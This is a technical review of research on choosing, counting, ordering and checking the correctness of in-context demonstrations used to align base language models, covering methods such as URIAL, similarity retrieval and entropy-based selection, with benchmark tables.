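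Retrieving similar demonstrations raised Llama-2-13B's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 11.4% to 78.4%. Random demonstrations from the same pool raised it to 62.9%, about three quarters of that improvement. Choosing by similarity added the other 15.5 points, even though the retrieved sets averaged slightly fewer demonstrations (9.4 versus 10.8).

This is fairly good evidence for retrieval, because both sets of demonstrations had answers in ChatGPT's style. It doesn't show that retrieval beats a carefully chosen fixed set, because Han did not test a fixed prompt, and the random demonstrations were not chosen for quality or for how well they worked together.

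One of his examples shows how retrieval might help with form. The user wanted a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. Of the five most similar prompts in the pool, one was about elements and four asked for poems on other subjects. Llama-2-13B sometimes wrote a rhyming poem about the elements, though in another attempt it only listed them. URIAL's three original demonstrations contain no poem to imitate.

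Another example shows a safety problem. When a user asked Llama-2-13B to insult them brutally and swear at them, the model refused in some attempts and insulted them in others. The two most similar prompts among the retrieved demonstrations asked for a dirty joke and for instructions on cursing someone, and ChatGPT had refused both. The next three were harmless and had ordinary answers. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. He also points out that a developer can look up which demonstrations preceded a bad answer and correct the pool, which is harder with training data.

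### URIAL's comparison with retrieval

Lin and colleagues retrieved examples from a much larger pool of about 800,000 queries and answers, taken from UltraChat and open-instruct. They kept pairs with longer answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.72 with retrieval, compared with 3.18 with plain fixed demonstrations and 4.33 with URIAL.

The improvement over plain fixed demonstrations may be due to the length of the retrieved examples rather than their similarity. The model's answers averaged 157 words with retrieved demonstrations and 87 with plain ones, possibly because the examples in the pool were longer. Lin and colleagues did not test random examples from this pool, which would have shown how much similarity contributed.

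URIAL's lead over retrieval is also hard to interpret:

| | Retrieved | URIAL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.98 | 4.22 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 4.52 | 4.81 | 0.29 |
| Factuality | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.16 |
| Depth | 3.62 | 3.88 | 0.26 |
| Engagement | 4.02 | 4.65 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 2.17 | 4.29 | 2.12 |

The differences between retrieval and URIAL on the six qualities add up to 3.70 points, and safety accounts for 2.12 of them, or 57%. On the other five qualities, retrieval averages 4.03 and URIAL averages 4.34. Engagement accounts for two fifths of the remaining difference.

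Every URIAL prompt included a system prompt, restyled answers and a refusal. The retrieval prompt had ordinary answers from the pool, and its safety score suggests that these seldom included a refusal, even when the user's query was malicious. URIAL's lead is largest on the two qualities that refusals and a friendly tone improve. The comparison shows that URIAL's complete prompt worked better than this retrieval system, but not that fixed examples were the reason.

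### Choosing examples by entropy

The examples an embedding model rates as most similar may not be the ones that help the language model most. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, found that the best examples depend on which language model is used. On one sentiment test, one random set of examples did better than another with Llama-2-7B but worse with Llama-2-13B.

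Their method, TopK + ConE, first retrieves 30 candidates by similarity. It then ranks them by how predictable they make the user's query, measured by conditional entropy:

$$H(x \mid c) = H(x, c) - H(c)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $c$ is the demonstration or group of demonstrations, and $H$ measures how surprising a text is to the language model. $H(x, c)$ is the surprise of the demonstrations and query together, so subtracting $H(c)$ leaves the surprise the query adds.

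If a query has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 after demonstration A, the total surprise is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. If the probabilities after demonstration B are 1/4 and 1/8, the total is 2 + 3 = 5 bits, so the method ranks A above B. It doesn't need an answer to the query, because it measures only how well the model predicts the query. Peng and colleagues conjecture that a model understands a query better, and so answers it better, when it finds the query less surprising.

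On seven classification tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 71.2% with random examples, 76.1% with the most similar ones and 77.9% with TopK + ConE. But in translation with three demonstrations, the most similar examples did worse than random ones in three of four language directions, while TopK + ConE did slightly better than random in all four.

Choosing examples by similar wording can be misleading. *In-Context Demonstration Selection with Cross Entropy Difference* (2023) gives an example where the nearest neighbour shares many words with the query but comes from a different task. The demonstration chosen by cross-entropy difference comes from the same task and has a more similar type of question.

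More recent tests still support both methods. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) compared them on tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and found TopK + ConE more accurate in all 36 comparisons, by 0.65 to 3.39 points. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure.

Wang and Jia compared 12 methods for prompting or choosing examples on four datasets where the model classifies what a user wants. They used five openly available models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Choosing examples by similarity remained a strong baseline, and no method was best in every case. Better selection helped small models most, and it could harm large ones when there were many closely related labels. Their own method ranked among the best using only two features, word similarity and relative length. These results are encouraging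 for retrieval on classification, but they provide little evidence about open-ended answers from a base model.

### RIDE's comparison

Hua and colleagues tested both methods on assistant-style answers. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct. The plain fixed set combined the two general demonstrations and the one safety demonstration with the best individual value impact.

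| Prompt | Five qualities other than safety | Safety | Average of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's system prompt alone | 3.12 | 2.24 | 2.98 |
| Plain fixed set | 3.46 | 2.55 | 3.31 |
| Most similar examples | 3.51 | 2.75 | 3.38 |
| TopK + ConE | 3.65 | 2.80 | 3.51 |
| URIAL | 4.10 | 4.42 | 4.15 |

Choosing examples by entropy scored 0.13 points higher than choosing them by similarity, but URIAL scored another 0.64 points higher. Safety accounts for 36% of URIAL's lead over the most similar examples, a smaller share than in Lin and colleagues' test. URIAL's lead on the other five qualities was larger than in that test, at 0.59 points compared with 0.32.

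The paper is unclear about whether the retrieved answers were restyled. It says that similarity retrieval drew on the candidate set, which an appendix defines as the restyled demonstrations, including those in the refusal style. Taken literally, this means that retrieval did worse than a fixed set even with restyled answers. But every fixed set of restyled demonstrations in the paper scored at least 3.95 on this model, so retrieval's score of 3.38 would be surprisingly low if its examples came from the same collection. The baselines may have used the original answers instead.

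Even if the answers were restyled, this was a weak test of retrieval, because a set of only 60 candidates would have nothing very similar to most queries. Lin and colleagues had over 10,000 times as many examples.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would draw both the retrieved examples and the fixed set from the same large pool of restyled answers, including refusals. Both methods would use the same system prompt, number of examples and decoding settings. Adding a third prompt with random examples from the pool would show how much choosing similar examples helps. Researchers would also need to report safety separately from the other qualities.

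The answers in Han's pool are fairly consistent in style because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them all. His experiment lacks only a comparison with a good fixed set. Extending the approach to 800,000 examples would mean rewriting all their answers, although a developer could save money by rewriting only the most useful ones.

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) uses a search guided by a reward function to automatically improve the answers in a general set of examples, then writes a system prompt suited to each model. The same kind of search could prepare answers for a retrieval pool.

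Retrieval would probably help most with requests that call for an unusual form, such as a poem or code, because a fixed set of three lists could push a model towards writing another list. For ordinary requests for advice or explanation, URIAL's demonstrations already show a suitable form, so a similar example would help less.

### The cost of changing the prompt

A fixed set of examples saves computation through caching. For each token, a language model calculates intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. These results depend only on the token and the text before it, so software can store and reuse them when every prompt begins with the same examples.

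URIAL's system prompt and demonstrations take up 1,011 tokens. Because they stay the same for every query, software with caching can process them once for 1,000 queries. Without caching, it would process about a million tokens, or up to three million at Han's limit of 3,000 tokens per prompt. A prompt with retrieved demonstrations can still begin with a cached system prompt, but reuse normally stops where the demonstrations start to differ.

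Even with caching, the stored results of a long prompt take up memory, and the model still uses them when writing each new token. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to adapt models to new tasks, lists this memory use and the initial processing among the main burdens of long prompts.

Retrieval also requires embedding the user's query and searching the pool, which usually takes little compute compared with running a large language model. TopK + ConE takes more compute because the language model has to score the query with each of the 30 candidates before it can start to answer.

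A developer could combine the two approaches by starting every prompt with a few fixed, restyled demonstrations, including a refusal, then adding one or two retrieved examples. The software could cache the fixed part, and the retrieved examples could show a form of answer that the fixed ones lack. The developer could use the same fair test to check whether the retrieved examples improve the answers enough to justify the extra computation.

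## How many examples are needed, and does their order matter?

In a fixed set of examples, one good example can give a base model much of the benefit, and published scores mostly stop improving somewhere between 3 and 30 examples. Researchers know much less about the effect of their order, because they have tested it almost entirely on tasks with short, checkable answers.

### One, three or eight examples

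Lin and colleagues tried URIAL with one, three and eight restyled examples. The one-example prompt has 543 tokens and keeps only the demonstration about renewable energy. The usual three-example prompt has 1,011 tokens. The eight-example prompt has 2,026 tokens and adds demonstrations on mathematics, coding, writing a poem, explaining a procedure, and safety.

| Base model and number of examples | Five qualities other than safety | Safety | Average of the six | Mean length in words |
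|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, three | 4.34 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B, eight | 4.25 | 4.97 | 4.37 | 179 |
| Mistral-7B, three | 4.58 | 4.92 | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B, eight | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 161 |
| Llama-2-70B, one | 4.57 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B, three | 4.69 | 4.96 | 4.74 | 171 |

On Llama-2-7B, using eight examples instead of three raised safety by 0.68 points but lowered all the other qualities. Depth fell most, from 3.88 to 3.68, and answers became about 20 words shorter, possibly because the new examples had shorter answers than the lists in the original three. The rise in safety probably comes from the added safety example, since small models seem to need refusals they can copy. Mistral-7B's safety score was already close to the maximum, and its average score hardly changed.

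These results are better evidence about the five added examples than about the effect of using eight. By contrast, *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* found that a balanced increase from 3 examples to 12 improved English scores in every category.

Llama-2-70B did well with a single example. Its average score was 3.33 with the zero-shot template, 4.62 with one example and 4.74 with three, so the one-example URIAL prompt produced about nine tenths of the improvement seen with three. Some of that improvement must come from the system prompt, which the zero-shot template lacks. Safety rose from 1.50 to 4.88 even though the only example was about renewable energy. Lin and colleagues published no one-example scores for the 7B models, which might have needed more examples.

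### Up to 250 examples

Llama 2's context window leaves little room for more than eight examples and an answer. Mistral-7B-v0.2 has a window of about 32,000 tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could test it with up to 50 examples. They could test Llama-3.1-8B with up to 250 because its window is about 128,000 tokens.

The examples were drawn at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 examples. Its developers had GPT-4 Turbo write each query and answer around a random pair of skills. In one example, which combines developing training programs with digital proficiency, a user wants to plan a computer course for older people. The answer is a guide in seven numbered parts, so SkillMix answers can be as structured as URIAL's without any restyling.

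First-turn MT-Bench scores rose with 3, 10 and 20 examples, then levelled off. Neither model clearly benefited from more than 30, and Llama-3.1-8B's score began to slip after 100. The curves were similar whether or not the prompt also contained URIAL's three examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that examples mainly let the model infer a style of response, which doesn't take many.

They also ran the random sets on AlpacaEval, which has ten times as many questions as MT-Bench. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three runs.

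| Random SkillMix examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92% | 2.99% |
| 1 | 11.98% | 8.66% |
| 3 | 12.50% | 11.56% |
| 10 | 14.86% | 15.11% |
| 20 | 13.20% | 15.18% |
| 30 | 12.45% | 13.90% |
| 40 | 12.51% | 14.95% |
| 50 | 13.80% | 15.49% |

For Mistral, the first example added 9 points and the next nine added about 3. Llama improved more gradually, but both models had nearly reached their best scores with ten examples. Beyond ten, scores rose and fell without a trend.

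About 50 SkillMix examples fit into Mistral's window, at roughly 600 tokens each. Ten would therefore take up around 6,000 tokens, compared with 1,800 for three, and would raise the win rate by two to four points. For many developers, that gain won't justify the extra memory and computation. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) proposes reducing this overhead by removing the demonstrations after the model has written the first part of its answer.

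The early plateau seems to occur only with open-ended requests. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on summarisation, translation and classification, where adding many examples clearly helped.

### Better and worse examples

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Evol-Instruct, a collection of 70,000 examples of varying complexity that they regard as lower in quality than SkillMix. It gave worse results than SkillMix on both models, on both turns and at every number of examples, and adding more examples did not make up for the difference in quality. Three random Evol-Instruct examples scored below URIAL's three on first turns, whereas three from SkillMix had scored at least as high as URIAL's.

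The comparison doesn't show what made the SkillMix examples better. Different methods produced the two collections, so their answers may differ in accuracy, detail, layout and length. Rewriting the Evol-Instruct answers to resemble SkillMix answers, while keeping the same queries, would help separate the effect of answer quality from that of query choice.

### Searching for the next example

Choosing examples carefully might achieve more than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search, which picks the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It started from URIAL's three examples:

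1. Draw 100 examples at random from SkillMix.
2. Add each of them to URIAL separately as a fourth example, producing 100 prompts.
3. Have the base model answer MT-Bench with each prompt, and score the answers with GPT-4 Turbo.
4. Keep the prompt with the highest first-turn score.
5. Repeat the process for a fifth and a sixth example, using only candidates that had scored well enough.

The first round alone requires 8,000 first-turn answers. Zhao and colleagues then rescored the winning prompts with GPT-4, the usual MT-Bench judge, and tested them on AlpacaEval.

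| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three | 7.00, 8.22% | 6.95, 7.28% |
| One more | 7.52, 7.53% | 7.61, 8.61% |
| Two more | 7.47, 7.78% | 7.77, 8.16% |
| Three more | 7.43, 8.55% | 7.81, 8.19% |

Most of the improvement on MT-Bench came from the fourth example. It raised Llama's score by 0.66 points, and the next two together added only 0.20. Mistral did not benefit from a fifth or sixth example. On both models, a single chosen example matched the best score achieved with any number of random ones. But most of the 100 candidates also improved the score when added as a fourth example, so the search for the best one explains only part of the gain.

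The MT-Bench gains may also be overstated, because Zhao and colleagues used the same 80 questions to choose the examples and to evaluate them. If 100 candidates were equally good and chance shifted their scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest score would still be about 0.25 points above the average. Rescoring with GPT-4 reduces the risk of fitting the prompt to one judge's preferences, but it doesn't remove the luck in the answers, since a model with greedy decoding will give nearly the same answers to the same questions.

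AlpacaEval is a fairer test because the search did not use its questions. On it, Mistral's win rate fell with one or two extra examples and ended only 0.33 points above URIAL's. Llama gained 1.33 points from the fourth example, then lost some of that gain.

With three random SkillMix examples and none of URIAL's, Mistral had a win rate of 12.50% and Llama 11.56%, well above the win rate with any greedy prompt. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also AlpacaEval's opponent and the basis for its judge, so copying its style may be an advantage. The greedy prompts also put URIAL's examples last, next to the user's query, where they may influence the answer more than the SkillMix examples before them.

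A search can make up for a weaker collection. When Zhao and colleagues searched Evol-Instruct for Mistral, adding the fourth, fifth and sixth examples brought the MT-Bench score to 7.46, 7.69 and 7.68, and the AlpacaEval win rate reached 9.22%. These final scores are higher than those from the SkillMix search, even though random Evol-Instruct examples did worse than random SkillMix ones. The same three examples did not help every other model. On Mixtral-8x22B, adding all three raised the MT-Bench score, but adding only the first two lowered it from 8.28 to 7.79.

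Automatic searches for better prompts have a similar problem on other tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, studied methods in which a language model repeatedly revises instructions or notes for a task. On Qwen3-8B, three of these methods consistently raised scores on the questions used to select the prompt. But on new questions, tested with three tuned models and five tasks, the best method significantly outperformed simple prompts in only 5 of the 15 model-task combinations. These methods didn't pick demonstrations, but the results illustrate why a developer should keep some questions out of the search.

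### Examples with two turns

Zhao and colleagues found that single-turn examples made models worse at MT-Bench's follow-up questions. Mistral's score on these questions fell as URIAL's three examples were added, and it kept falling with more examples from SkillMix. With enough examples, both base models scored lower on these questions than they had with none.

The layout of the prompt may explain the problem. In a series of single-turn examples, each query changes the subject, so the previous answer is irrelevant. The earlier turns of a real conversation have the same format, so they look like more examples. A model that continues this pattern will treat a follow-up as an unrelated question. Zhao and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the style of the examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples did not cause it.

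Two-turn examples show the model that a query can refer to what came before. Zhao and colleagues took random SkillMix examples and had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for each. They added three or six of the resulting two-turn examples to URIAL, with or without a line of text separating them from the single-turn examples.

| Prompt | Second turn: Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Second turn: Llama-3.1-8B |
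|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 5.88 | 6.43 |
| The same, with a separating line | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and six two-turn examples | 5.89 | 6.26 |
| The same, with a separating line | 5.78 | 6.33 |
| Official tuned model, no examples | 7.21 | 7.73 |

Three two-turn examples raised Llama's second-turn score by 1.12 points, and the separating line added another 0.28. Mistral gained less than Llama from the examples and more from the line. First-turn scores also improved, by 0.21 to 0.47 points over URIAL. Using six examples instead of three did not improve results further. The best prompts still scored about one point below the tuned models.

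The separating line contains no information about how to answer a follow-up, yet it improved the scores when there were three two-turn examples. This supports the idea that a model can have trouble telling where the examples end and the conversation starts. But the line did not help Mistral when there were six, so its effect is unreliable. A developer building a chatbot should include some two-turn examples, but a few seem to be enough.

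### Order in classification tasks

For some classification tasks, a prompt can work or fail depending on the order of its examples. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) took four film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative and tried all 24 possible orders on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the order, the same model could label over 85% of new reviews correctly or do little better than guessing, which would get 50% right.

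"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" found no order of examples that worked well across models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next largest. Rankings of the 24 possible orders of four examples by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.05 between a smaller and a larger GPT-3 model. Adding examples raised accuracy but left large differences between orders. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks, but not all.

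Most of the bad orders led the model to give nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to find better ones without extra labelled data. They had the model write new texts, then measured how evenly it spread its predictions over the labels with each order:

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{v} p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of texts that receive label $v$. If the model labels half the texts positive, the entropy is 1 bit. If it labels 90% of them positive, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the method ranks the order that gave the even split higher. Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average across 11 tasks.

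In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that the predictions were lopsided partly because GPT-3 tended to repeat answers from the end of the prompt, which they call recency bias. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. This model's accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order of one set of four examples.

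The bias also affected factual questions, where the model could give any answer. GPT-3 repeated the answer from the first of four examples 8.5 percentage points more often than would have been correct, and the answer from the fourth 16.1 points more often.

These experiments used models from 2019 and 2020. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples in ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. Order was therefore nearly as important as the choice of examples, but both effects were modest compared with the swings reported in 2021.

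On mathematics problems, where the model writes out a solution before its final answer, the choice of examples had a 46% larger effect than their order. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order on another. *D.Va* (2025) found an even smaller effect of order with examples chosen by its own method. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 75.19 and 75.42 across three ways of ordering them.

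### Order in an assistant prompt

There seems to be no published test of how the order of demonstrations affects a base model's assistant-style answers. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) lists open-ended generation as unexplored, and Li and colleagues did not test dialogue. The nearest result comes from tuned models, where *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that the examples closest to the query influence behaviour most. In their October 2026 survey, Park and colleagues still list the order of demonstrations among the causes of unreliable prompting.

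The usual methods for finding a good order offer little help here because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, they generally need a limited set of labels, whereas an assistant can answer a request for advice in countless ways. Trying every order also quickly becomes impractical, since ten examples can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

Order may matter less for tone and layout than for labels. URIAL's answers about detectives and renewable energy are both friendly numbered lists, so a model that copied only the last one would write in much the same style whichever came last. Refusals are different, because a refusal encourages the model to decline the next request, while a helpful list encourages it to answer. URIAL's original prompt puts the refusal first, farthest from the user's query. If recency bias carries over to assistant prompts, moving the refusal to the end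 could make a small model safer, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The last example does not always decide the response, though, since Han's model sometimes complied with the request for insults even when the two examples nearest the query were refusals. The effect of order would be easy to test properly with URIAL, whose three examples have only six possible orders. Researchers could run all six on just-eval-instruct and add a benchmark such as XSTest to count unnecessary refusals.

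## Does it matter whether the example answers are correct?

A developer can check three fixed answers by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands in a retrieval pool. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how wrong answers affect the model's output. When the answer is a single label, such as "positive" or "negative", wrong labels often do little harm. In a prompt for an assistant, example answers that don't address the question do a lot of harm, but the effect of answers that are on topic but false is still largely unknown.

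Format, relevance and truth can vary separately, as these invented answers to "Why does bread go stale?" show:

| Answer | Assistant's format? | Relevant? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good question! The starch in a loaf slowly firms up after baking, so the crumb feels dry." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Good question! The yeast in a loaf revives after baking and uses up the water." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Good question! Wind turbines use moving air to drive a generator." | Yes | No | Yes |
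| "Starch." | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer about wind turbines is true but useless here. An experiment that pairs questions with the wrong answers therefore tests relevance, not truth.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Five were base models, including GPT-3, and the sixth was a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from examples. The tests used 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones, though the two largest models were tested on only six of the 26 datasets. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations.

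Min and colleagues replaced the correct label in each demonstration with a random one from the same task. In a sentiment task, for example, a glowing film review might be labeled "negative" instead of "positive". This lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Random labels are sometimes right by chance, about half the time when a task has two possible labels. Min and colleagues therefore also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. On multiple-choice tasks, the 6-billion-parameter base model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it had gained from correct demonstrations. On classification tasks it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

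Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered performance more. Replacing the task's own texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Demonstrations with only texts or only labels were about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse.

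Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of a text followed by a label. The model already learned to link a glowing review with the word "positive" during pre-training. Their random labels were often wrong, but they kept this format and were still possible answers, such as "negative" for a question about sentiment.

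### Tasks where wrong labels do harm

These averages hide large differences between tasks. Min and colleagues found a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one financial dataset. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J's accuracy on a hate speech dataset differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels.

Yoo and colleagues measured how strongly accuracy depends on correct labels by fitting a straight line:

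$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Here $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and the slope $\beta_1$ is how sensitive the model is to label correctness. Across 17 classification datasets, the slope reached 0.309 in this setup, so changing every label from correct to incorrect would lower accuracy by about 31 points. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

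Some of the disagreement with Min and colleagues comes from how each group got labels from the model. The direct method picks the most likely label given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most likely. The channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels. Min and colleagues used both methods, but relied on the channel method when they varied the share of correct labels in classification.

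The choice of tasks also affects the average. On tasks where sensitivity was below 0.1, models performed poorly even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower accuracy much when it is already near chance, so including these tasks makes correct labels look less important than they are.

Unbalanced labels may also have affected the hate speech result. If 14 of 16 examples are labelled "not hateful", reversing all the labels leaves 14 labelled "hateful", and the model may then favour that label simply because it is common in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels in the prompts for several unbalanced datasets, sensitivity fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX.

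Consistently wrong labels do more harm than random ones. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) swapped labels by a fixed rule, so every text in a class received the same wrong label. With 40 demonstrations, these labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points relative to correct labels, while random labels lowered it by 15. The model chose the rule's label more often as the number of false demonstrations grew, so it was copying the pattern and not just making random errors.

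Halawi and colleagues also studied how these errors arise inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction after each one. In GPT-J, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy up to about the thirteenth layer, then diverged. With false demonstrations, stopping after layer 16 gave 47.7% accuracy, while running the whole model gave 37.4%. Llama-2-7B also did better on all 14 tasks when stopped early. False examples therefore don't seem to remove the information the model could use to find the right answer. The later layers override that information by copying from the prompt.

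### The step from labels to style

Lin and colleagues cite Min and colleagues twice in support of URIAL. They first cite the paper for observing that in-context learning is highly sensitive to the style of the examples, and say this helped inspire them to restyle the answers. Later, they summarise the paper's finding as showing that in-context learning mostly concerns "the style and format of demonstrations, rather than their truth content".

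Min and colleagues showed that pairing texts with labels matters, but their experiment did not test style. They did not vary tone, length or layout, and their tasks had no answers long enough to be friendly or well organised. They suspected that correct outputs might also be unnecessary for open-ended generation, but did not test this because it is hard to write answers that are wrong and otherwise typical of correct ones. URIAL's results are better evidence that style matters, though its demonstrations had sensible, relevant answers.

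### Mismatched answers in an assistant prompt

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on two base models with open-ended requests. They used URIAL's three demonstrations, and a set of six that added three found by their greedy search. In each set, they removed the questions or answers, or paired the questions with different answers. The table shows first-turn MT-Bench scores.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
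|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three demonstrations, complete examples raised Mistral's score by 0.47 points and Llama's by 0.70. The answers alone raised them by 0.42 and 0.58. The models could evidently get most of the benefit from the answers' tone, layout and level of detail, even without the matching questions.

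Questions alone were worse than nothing, perhaps because a list of questions encourages a base model to write another question.

With six demonstrations, the answers alone produced only about half of the gain. This suggests that the questions contribute more in a larger set, but the comparison is biased toward the complete examples, because the greedy search used this same benchmark to pick the three extra examples with their questions included.

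Mismatched answers did no better than an empty prompt, and usually did much worse. Shifting the answers by one place kept the same well-written text in the prompt, but a question about renewable energy might now be followed by instructions for frying a turkey. A model that continues this pattern will give the user an unrelated reply, so the low scores are partly a sign that the model followed its examples. They also show that a good format can't make up for irrelevant answers.

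With six demonstrations, the gap between mismatched and correct answers widened in five of the six comparisons, and Llama's score with shifted answers fell to 2.13. More examples presumably make the mismatch look more like a rule. Mistral's score with shifted answers did not follow this trend and rose from 5.04 to 5.59.

Random answers from the same category, such as the answer to a different coding question, did less harm than answers from other categories in all four cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because a coding answer at least has the right form for a coding question. But such an answer is also closer in subject, so relevance could explain the difference equally well.

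Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content and, above all, correct style are crucial, and that not all of Min and colleagues' findings carry over to instruction following. The two experiments are less contradictory than they seem because they used different kinds of wrong answers. Min and colleagues' random sentiment labels were still possible answers to their questions, whereas Zhao and colleagues used irrelevant answers, such as a turkey recipe in response to a question about energy. Zhao and colleagues showed that irrelevant answers are harmful, but they did not test answers written to be relevant but false.

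### False answers that stay on topic

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, separated relevance from correctness, though on tasks with short answers or code. In one of their examples, a demonstration asks for the smallest unit of an organ, and the correct answer is "cells". They replaced this with "tissues", which is false but relevant, or with "Earth", which is irrelevant. They then asked Llama-2-7B-chat to name the smallest units of living things, and in all three cases it repeated the demonstration's answer.

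They repeated this across six datasets of factual questions, reading comprehension and code. GPT-4 wrote the false but relevant answers, and the irrelevant ones came from other tasks. The table shows average scores when all the answers in the pool were correct and when 60% were not:

| Model | All correct | 60% false but relevant | 60% irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 45.1 | 30.7 | 18.9 |
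| Mistral-7B | 34.9 | 26.6 | 19.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.5 | 15.0 | 7.7 |

False but relevant answers reduced each model's performance a little over half as much as irrelevant ones did. This was true of both Llama-2-7B-chat, which is tuned, and OPT-6.7B, which is a base model. Correctness therefore matters on these tasks, but relevance matters more. On the two coding datasets, false but relevant answers did little harm to Llama-2-7B-chat's performance when the examples were random, possibly because an incorrect command still shows the right syntax.

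Errors in the example answers do more harm when examples are retrieved for their similarity to the user's question. On GeoQuery, where the model turns questions into database queries, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 44.2 with the most similar examples and 28.0 with random ones. When 60% of the answers in the example pool were irrelevant, it scored 10.0 with similar examples and 14.1 with random ones. This may be because a model is more likely to copy an answer when its question closely resembles the user's.

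Gao and colleagues also propose a way to filter out bad examples. They measure how surprising each example is to the model. If an example is unusually surprising compared with similar ones in the pool, they replace it with a less surprising neighbour. On a set of science questions with 60% irrelevant answers, filtering raised the score with retrieved examples from 29.3 to 48.1. The method needs a mostly correct pool, and its benefit shrank as the share of errors grew to 90%.

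Studies of step-by-step reasoning also suggest that relevance matters more than correctness. Min and colleagues cite an experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) in which pairing a problem with the reasoning from a different example hurt performance significantly, while wrong equations hurt it less than expected. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that examples with logically invalid reasoning did nearly as well as valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and better than examples with no reasoning.

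It is unclear how far this applies to base models. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) describes a similar test that keeps the facts from each question but makes the later steps invalid. In preliminary runs, GPT-3 without instruction tuning gained little from worked reasoning of any kind, so there was little benefit that invalid steps could remove.

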